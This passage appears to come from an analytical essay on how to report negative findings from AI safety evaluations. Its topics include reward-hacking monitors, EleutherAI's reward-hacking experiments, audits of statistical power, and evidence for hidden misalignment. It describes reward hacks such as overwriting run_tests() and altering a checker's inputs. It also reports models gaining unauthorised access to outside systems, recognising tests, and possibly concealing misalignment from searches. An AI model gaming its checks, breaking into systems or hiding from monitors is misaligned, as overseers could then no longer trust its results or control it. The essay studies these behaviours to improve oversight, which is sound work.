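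A technical fault during training may have weakened that protection. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, it gave the reward code access to the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from affecting the reward. Anthropic is unsure how much this changed the model. The affected episodes all came from three areas (operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks), so it would make sense to measure the monitor's sensitivity separately there.

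The company concludes that its monitoring gives it "strong (though not perfect) observability" into reward hacks. The tests support this for common hacks of familiar kinds, but they do not support claim A for any run, because a monitor that misses whole kinds of hack cannot show that a run contained none.

### EleutherAI's null result

Academic and non-profit researchers also publish negative findings, and these need the same information. EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking so it could study it, and mostly failed. It built about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. In the easiest, the model only has to insert specific text as a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker calculates the right answers from the same inputs it passes to the model's program, so the program can change those inputs to ones with known answers. Every problem description contained a hint that could in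 principle let a model work out the exploit.

The researchers trained mainly two Qwen 3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They gave the models either single attempts or repeated attempts with feedback, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack "very slowly, if at all" unless the prompt told them to look for hacks, and no run within EleutherAI's budget reached a high rate of hacking.

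EleutherAI measured hacking by comparing the reward from an exploitable checker with the reward from a secure one. In an example run, the gap between them grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Buggy programs that weren't hacks also widened the gap when the exploitable checker had too few tests to catch the bugs, and they accounted for many of the apparent hacks. This error strengthens the negative finding, since successful hacks must have been rarer than the gap suggests. But the measure leaves out failed attempts to hack and any hacks that also passed the secure checker.

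The finding supports a version of claim B, that the hack rate stayed low, but not claim A, because some hacking occurred. EleutherAI doesn't give a threshold for a high rate or the number of runs. If ten runs with the same settings had all avoided widespread hacking, the 95% upper bound on the share of such runs that end in it would be 26%. But the researchers varied the settings, and a single run without widespread hacking only lowers the upper bound for its settings to 95%.

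EleutherAI then checked whether the result was specific to the Qwen models by fine-tuning several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and testing them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, one of OpenAI's open models, both found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI therefore moved its work to GPT-OSS, treating the null result as specific to Qwen rather than as evidence that reinforcement learning rarely leads to hacking.

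Even that conclusion may be too broad, because a smaller Qwen 3 model in the open benchmark by Wong, Engels and Nanda learned to overwrite `run_tests()` within about 100 steps and ended up hacking in 79% of test episodes. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a hacking habit from one coding problem to another, which could explain both results. Every problem in the benchmark had the same loophole, so the model didn't need to transfer between kinds of exploit. EleutherAI used 26 kinds of exploit, with about 29 problems for each if it spread them evenly. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the number of loopholes.

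The researchers' aims also affect how much weight the finding deserves. EleutherAI wanted to find hacking, so it had a strong reason to keep looking. When a developer hopes for a clean result, that incentive is weaker, and readers need to know more about how thorough the search was.

### Audits of published claims

Two audits have compared the evidence from AI evaluations with the claims that people base on it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi examined published evaluations that reported that a model lacked some dangerous capability. For each, they asked whether the evaluation could have rejected the null hypothesis that the model succeeds at or above a threshold rate. Several widely cited evaluations had too little power to do so at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

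An evaluation can be too small for any result to show that a model's success rate is below a threshold. Suppose a policy assumes that a model succeeds in less than 1% of attempts, and evaluators see no successes in 50 attempts. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is then 5.8%, so even the best possible result is consistent with a rate more than five times the threshold.

These verdicts depend on the thresholds, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi had to infer from the policy claims. Someone who inferred a higher threshold could find the same evaluation adequate. The audit concerns what models can do, while a claim about reward hacking is usually about what they tend to do. One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, however much the prompt helped. The hack rate depends on the prompts and tasks the model normally receives, so a larger sample alone would not turn a capability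 test into a good test for hacking.

Kaur compared the sizes of eight existing test sets for harmful outputs with the sizes needed to support a claim of safety. The test sets were large enough for common kinds of harm but about 1,000 times too small for the rarest. The formula described earlier gives a similar figure. If the elevated rate is one in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, it takes about 460,000 clean trials to lower the odds that the true rate is the elevated one by a factor of ten. That is almost 900 times the 520 requests in AdvBench.

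Kaur sets three conditions for a safety evaluation. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those the model will receive in use, and success on the test must reflect a general property of the model rather than familiarity with that kind of test. Running more trials can satisfy only the first condition.

Kaur's audit shows which claims the test sets could support at assumed rates of harm, but it does not measure how often developers claim more than their evidence allows. Although neither audit was about reward hacking, both show that the problem Altman and Bland found in clinical trials also occurs in AI evaluations.

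### The case for reporting a search in words

A developer can reply that "we found no evidence" honestly describes a search and does not assert that the behaviour is absent. Readers would know less without it. A precise bound can also mislead if it comes from a test that the model recognised as one, or from a detector whose sensitivity nobody has measured on similar transcripts. Ulurmak and Kurban followed a similar principle in their survey, keeping only a narrower, qualitative version of a study's result when the study did not give details such as the number of attempts or the judge used.

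This argument supports modest wording, but it is a poor reason to leave out the counts. A developer who doubts a bound can publish the number of transcripts, the number of flags and the results of any test of the detector, and let readers calculate bounds under their own assumptions. Anthropic redacts parts of its reports to protect intellectual property, and the number of training episodes may well be sensitive. But the number of planted hacks that a monitor caught would help competitors little, and Anthropic has published the sizes of its two searches for break-ins.

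Authors can also overinterpret their own searches. In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to operational failures, because its models appeared to have believed that the real systems they attacked were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that the models had repeatedly said so in their reasoning. Anthropic later changed the evidence about the models' surroundings and reran them from points within the transcripts. When the changes made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the incidents a form of misalignment and says it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

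The company reasonably limited its first analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The later correction would have been less surprising if the company had clearly stated what that analysis could not detect.

A verbal rating is particularly hard for readers to check. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally described alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". Someone who read only the summary could not have spotted the mistake, because the rating did not follow from any figure they could recalculate.

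A series of clean results is weaker evidence if the company could choose after each search whether to publish than if it had committed in advance to publishing everything. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomes the amount of unflattering information in the August report, presuming that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing such findings, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

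### Whether several lines of evidence make up for weak ones

The strongest defence is that no safety argument depends on a single negative finding. Kaur likewise distinguishes how much one source of evidence can show from whether several sources together justify releasing a model.

The August *Risk Report* sets out its argument about misalignment in eight claims. They run from the judgement that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly to the judgement that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. One of them is that severe and pervasive misalignment, of a kind Anthropic does not know about, is "very unlikely". Four narrower judgements support this claim:

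| Source of evidence | Anthropic's judgement of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Attempts to train misaligned models on purpose | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

None of the four sources alone supports "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. Suppose each source rated "unlikely" would alone move a reader from even odds to a 20% chance, and each rated "somewhat unlikely" to a 35% chance. If the sources are independent, together they lower the odds by a factor of about 55 (4 × 4 × 1.86 × 1.86), to a chance of 1.8%. If all four reflect the same underlying observations, the chance stays at about 20%, and "very unlikely" would be too strong.

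The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because the sources share some weaknesses. The report lists four limitations of its analysis. Models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, they may recognise tests more often, some forms of misalignment that appear only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and a model's abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Each of the first three would make several kinds of search less sensitive at once.

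When searches share a weakness, there is a limit to how much evidence further searches can add. Suppose three searches would each lower the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of five on their own. If they were independent, together they would lower the odds by a factor of 125. But if a misaligned model has a 10% chance of concealing itself well enough to pass every search, the three together lower the odds by a factor of only about ten, and more searches of the same kind cannot raise that factor above ten. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is in a test, the total evidence from all the tests is limited by what that strategy reveals.

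Anthropic addresses this problem for earlier models by arguing that it would have expected to see warning signs if they had consistently pursued harmful goals, because they could not reliably hide such goals across a large amount of use. This makes the absence of signs informative, since it gives a reason to think the search would have found them. In the April update, Anthropic gave the argument less weight because the gap in ability between Mythos Preview and its predecessor was larger than the gaps between earlier releases.

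The lines of evidence in the April update are less independent for reward hacking than they look. Anthropic lists three in rough order of importance. The first is that the most concerning misalignment would leave signs in the training data, which its monitoring would probably catch. The second is that its environments do not reward power-seeking. The third is its experience with earlier models. However, the monitoring misses some kinds of hack, and the evidence about the environments comes from a scoring process for which Anthropic gives no measured sensitivity. Neither could reliably reveal a hack that looks like ordinary work, and an earlier model that had learned the same hack might not have revealed it either.

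The Mythos Preview case supports both sides. Monitoring during training had found some reward hacking that loosely resembled the model's later misbehaviour, but it was unclear to Anthropic how this would carry over to real use, so the company did not know the level of risk when it first released the model to its own staff. The most concerning behaviour appeared when staff used the model, not in the evaluations. As the defence predicts, one line of evidence caught what the others had missed, but only after people had started using the model. Evidence about the training run (claims A and B) had not settled how the model would behave afterwards (claim C).

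The ratings have also changed as new evidence has come in. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised the rating for one category of chemical and biological risk, after Anthropic disclosed a classifier gap that it had failed to notice for eleven months. A clean record from that period is weaker evidence than it seemed, because the classifier could not detect anything that fell within the gap. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in one of its assessments than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in ability.

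The overall rating provides little information about hack rates because it concerns catastrophic harm, and a model could hack its tests often without causing any. A rating of "low" is therefore not good evidence for any of claims A to D.

Outside reviewers can help if they have enough access. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. METR was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought that other similar behaviour might also have gone undetected. Most of the findings in the first table are likewise missing a figure for sensitivity.

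Reviewers have had different levels of access. For *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a different part of an earlier risk report, METR had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested only minor changes and METR kept its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the searches missed anything. Under its agreement to investigate the break-ins, METR has wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff, so it could repeat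 parts of the search and estimate what the first one missed.

### A reporting template

A useful negative finding can still be short. It should give the following information, and say so where the developer does not have it:

- the behaviour, how severe it had to be to count, and the set of episodes or tasks that the claim covers
- how many episodes the developer examined, out of how many, from how many environments and runs, and how the developer chose them
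- what detected the behaviour, and how many known cases it caught in a test
- how many episodes it flagged, and how many of those reviewers confirmed or dismissed
- the upper confidence bound and its main assumptions
- the kinds of behaviour or situation that the search could not cover

Anthropic's finding about the four break-ins shows what this changes. The original is one sentence, in which the company says it found no evidence of coordination between agents, of goals beyond the task, or of attempts to evade oversight. The 35% bound in the table treats the seven runs as independent, but four of them were runs of the same evaluation against the same target. Counting each evaluation once leaves four observations and a bound of 53%. For the parts about coordination and oversight, Anthropic could have written:

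> We examined seven runs, from four cybersecurity evaluations, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These are all the incidents of this severity that our searches have found. We have studied three of the four evaluations in depth. We looked for attempts to evade oversight and found none. Our methods caught [number] of [number] attempts planted in transcripts. If they catch every attempt, and each evaluation counts as one independent observation, up to 53% of similar incidents could still involve an attempt to evade oversight (95% confidence). Each run had only one model, so these runs provide almost no evidence about whether models would coordinate.
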